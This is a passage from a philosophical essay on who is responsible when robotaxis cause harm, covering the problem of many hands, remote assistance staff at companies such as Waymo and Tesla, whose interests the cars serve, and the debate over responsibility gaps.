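The best reply on behalf of developers is that people often control things they can't program. A bus company can't set the gap its drivers leave beside a cyclist, but it selects and trains them, rides along to check, and takes bad ones off the road, and we hold it to account for doing this well. A robotaxi company can do all of this with its driving model, and can test it in more situations than any bus company could test a driver. But a bus driver who hears once that children have started using a new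 crossing will understand why she should slow down there. The robotaxi company may have to collect recordings, retrain the model and test it again, and until then every car in the fleet has the same weakness. In the meantime, the company can restrict the ODD, which works whatever the model has learned.

### Who knew, and who could decide?

Suppose a robotaxi that is bad at detecting wheelchair users at dusk hits someone in a wheelchair. A contractor's staff had labelled the training images using an instruction sheet with no category for wheelchairs. The engineer who wrote the sheet expected the test team to find any gaps. The testers found slightly worse results at dusk, but reported an average that met the target. The executive who approved the release read the average. Each did a fairly normal job, and none knew the car was dangerous to wheelchair users.

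Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. It is a serious difficulty for the tracing condition, because nobody in this case both understood the car's limits and was accountable for them.

Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars*, distinguish *designers*, who have a say in the main choices, such as whether a system will rely on its user, from *coders*, who mostly carry out what designers have specified. They hold designers responsible for higher-level decisions and coders for lower-level ones, but admit that the line isn't always sharp. In the wheelchair case, the labellers were in the coder's position because they followed the sheet. The engineer who wrote it made a design decision, though she may have thought of it as paperwork. Many of the choices that matter in learned models are like this. Someone who decides which recordings to throw away may affect the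 car's behaviour more than anyone who writes code.

Borenstein and colleagues also discuss the Ford Pinto, a 1970s American car whose rear fuel tank made it dangerous when hit from behind. Its engineers had met the safety standards of the time. The philosopher Richard De George argued that engineers shouldn't generally have to challenge their managers over such a danger, because they could lose their careers, and that regulators should be mainly responsible for correcting it. Borenstein and colleagues disagree, because people can die before regulators act. They prefer a rule written by a group of computing professionals, engineers and ethicists, under which everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system shares responsibility for its foreseeable effects.

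People who share responsibility can each bear more than a small part of it. If two people each forget to lock a gate that both should have checked, neither is only half at fault. But the rule covers foreseeable effects, and in the wheelchair case each person could foresee only a little. Borenstein and colleagues acknowledge that people will disagree about what a designer should have foreseen, especially when the technology is new. They cite an estimate that a self-driving car contains 100 million lines of code, about ten times as many as a fighter jet. They also worry that rival companies will keep trade secrets from each other, making it harder to verify that all their cars work safely together. A company that buys its driving system from a supplier may have a similar problem.

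Porter addresses the problem of many hands by accepting that several people are responsible. She calls people who hand a task to a machine *principals*. High-level principals design, constrain and approve the system, while low-level principals put it to use. Jacinta is a low-level principal because she let the car drive. A robotaxi passenger fits that description much less well, since she only booked a ride. The operations staff who sent the car out that evening fit it better.

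On Porter's account, the injury to the wheelchair user is attributable to the people who approved the car, even if no single person knew enough to prevent it. The victim therefore has somebody to question. The tracing condition was also meant to give the company someone who would have foreseen the problem, and Porter's account doesn't do that.

Companies can do something about what their staff don't know, because they decide how to divide the work. An executive needs to know what the car does badly, even if she doesn't understand its 100 million lines of code. She could ask for results by type of pedestrian and time of day instead of an average. If a company arranges its reports so that nobody has to look at the bad results together, it is partly responsible for its staff's ignorance. But a small supplier that labels images for ten customers may have no way to find out how those customers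 use the images.

### People who step in during the ride

Developers also share control with people who act while the car is on the road. One such group is *remote assistance* staff, who help a car from an office when its software can't handle a situation. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about these staff.

Most of the companies insisted that their remote staff only give advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, compared them to the dispatchers who talk to human truck drivers. Its staff can't steer or brake, and if nobody answers a request, the lorry should still be able to pull over safely. At May Mobility, remote staff can approve a manoeuvre outside the car's usual permitted behaviour, but the car checks it first and can reject it. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 mph, but told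 the senator that nobody had used it outside training.

Tesla was the exception, because its remote operators can take direct control if the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. In its reply, Tesla called this a last resort for moving a car that is in a bad position. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin that apparently happened while a remote operator was driving. In July 2025 a remote operator drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence. In January 2026 a remotely driven car hit a barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor at the wheel and no passengers. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported in July that Tesla had filed four more crash reports, one of them classified in the filing as a remote-operator collision.

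So Tesla's operators do have operational control, though briefly and at low speed. At the other companies, the delays alone rule out anything like driving. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those in the Philippines. A car at 25 mph travels about 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds. The worker also has to look at the scene and answer, which takes "a matter of seconds", and in five seconds the car would travel 56 metres. The software therefore has to react alone if a child runs into the road.

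*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, presents the delays as a serious danger. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe, but says that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote advice. Its concern therefore applies mainly to Tesla, which gave no figure for its delay.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often their staff help. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks they keep quiet because the answer would show "how not-capable these systems really are", according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. The companies say the figures are trade secrets.

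Waymo's other figures put a rough limit on how much help its remote assistance agents can give. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provides 400,000 rides a week. That comes to 11,760 agent hours a week, or an average of at most 106 seconds per ride, which is too little for the agents to be secretly driving the cars. But if a typical exchange takes ten seconds, they would have time for about ten per ride, so help could be either rare or routine. Waymo says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers.

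Waymo's low crash rate results from both the cars and the remote staff, so judging the evidence on safety requires knowing how often the cars need help. The staff contribute little to that rate if the cars seldom need them. But if the cars need help several times a ride, the company could make its service more dangerous by cutting training or hiring fewer people, even if the software stayed the same.

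Advice can also decide what the car does. The companies say that their cars ignore dangerous suggestions, and the senator's office replies that a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin because of a remote worker's wrong answer. Both claims can be true. A car can reject a proposed path if it detects a cyclist there, as a Waymo car does in one of the company's videos. It is much less able to reject the answer to a factual question, because it asked the question when it was unsure. The senator's office wonders whether the worker had an American driving licence, but the worker was in Michigan, so a missing licence probably wasn't the problem.

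The people who give this advice therefore make judgements in real time without driving the car. The developer still has some control over the decision, because the company decided what a car may ask and who answers. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey has said that he will introduce a bill with standards for the staff's location, qualifications and delays, and for reporting. The reporting rules would probably help most, since nobody outside the companies can currently tell how much location, qualifications and delays matter.

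Passengers have less influence than remote staff. They choose the destination and can ask for help, but they can't take over in a car without controls. Federal regulators are making such cars easier to approve, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Public authorities have more influence than passengers because they write the traffic rules, close roads and grant permits. Mecacci and colleagues count policymakers as well as engineers among the people who can control a car without being near it.

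### Whose reasons does the car respond to?

Cyclists and pedestrians can also influence a robotaxi, though only crudely, by moving in front of it to make it stop. Mecacci and colleagues expect some people to exploit this once they learn how cautious the cars are. But they point out that cyclists and pedestrians, unlike passengers, never chose driverless cars.

Even if engineers alone decide how a car behaves, it could protect cyclists very well. The danger to a cyclist is a reason to leave her more room, whoever notices it. A car that leaves more room therefore responds to a reason that matters to her, and in that sense her reasons count even if nobody consulted her.

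Engineers may guess wrong about what people want from autonomous vehicles. A company might assume that cyclists mainly want cars to keep their distance when passing, when they are most frightened by cars that stay close behind. The company could find this out by asking cyclists. But where people's interests conflict, good guesses aren't enough, because somebody has to decide whose interest gives way.

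Mecacci and colleagues object to cars that imitate human driving, including its violations. They argue that a driver may sometimes break a traffic rule if she must do so to avoid a substantial risk, the violation is no more serious than necessary, and she can be made to explain it in public. But a manufacturer that designs thousands of cars to break a rule has, in their view, effectively changed a law made by an elected government, without any authority to do so.

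Making people adapt to the cars isn't obviously fairer. Mecacci and colleagues discuss devices that would buzz to warn pedestrians of traffic, and worry that pedestrians would have to give up some freedom for the convenience of people in cars. They cite a European expert group which recommended that automated vehicles adapt to vulnerable road users, rather than the reverse. Mecacci and colleagues propose deciding, for each part of the traffic system, who ought to control it. A developer could apply this by letting the traffic authority decide when a car may cross a solid line, while still deciding how gently the car does so. This would shift some control from the developer to the people affected.

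### Is there still a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias thought that a learning machine's makers couldn't fairly be held responsible for behaviour they could neither predict nor control. In 2007, Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons. He concluded that it would be unfair or pointless to hold the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself responsible for a war crime. He suggested that blaming the programmer would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He thought armies shouldn't use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for the deaths.

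The comparison between developers and parents is weaker for cars. We stop blaming parents largely because their grown-up children can be held responsible for what they do. A robotaxi can never be held responsible, however much it has learned, and its developer can recall it at any time.

Daniel Tigard argued in 2020 that there is no responsibility gap. In his view, responsibility takes several forms, including having to explain what happened and having to put it right, and some can remain when another is absent. This fits cases where a developer did nothing wrong but still owes an injured person an explanation. The argument may not satisfy someone who thinks the developer deserves blame.

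In 2022, Peter Königs asked people who worry about responsibility gaps when exactly these gaps arise and why they would be bad. The second question is harder to answer than it looks. When lightning kills a walker, nobody is responsible, and we don't think anything has gone morally wrong. If a carefully tested robotaxi causes far fewer deaths than human drivers do, a few deaths with nobody to blame might be acceptable. But unlike lightning, a robotaxi is on the road because a company chose to put it there, and a company that expected to escape blame would have less reason to be careful.

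In 2023, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp proposed talking about *control gaps* instead of responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms are blameless and so leave no responsibility gap. Where blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on the designers, manufacturers or regulators who allowed the risk. For them, the real problem is a control gap, where a machine is riskier than it morally ought to be. The practical advantage is that a developer can look for a control gap before anybody gets hurt, whereas a responsibility gap becomes visible only when people start looking for someone to blame.

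When a company has taken every reasonable precaution and the risk was justified, these positions differ less than they seem to, because none of them would blame the engineers. Matthias would find a responsibility gap, Porter would say that the harm is attributable but nobody is blameworthy, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call the harm blameless. If the company recklessly released a car whose behavior it couldn't predict, nearly everyone except a strict follower of Matthias would blame the people who approved the release.

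The wheelchair case is harder for those who deny the gap. The risk was too high, so the harm wasn't just bad luck, yet the labellers, the engineer, the testers and the executive may each have a reasonable excuse. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp can say that control was missing, but the victim might still ask who was at fault. We could blame the company, as we often do, but philosophers disagree about whether a company can be guilty when none of its members is. If the gap exists, it comes more from how people organised their work around the learning machine than from the machine itself.
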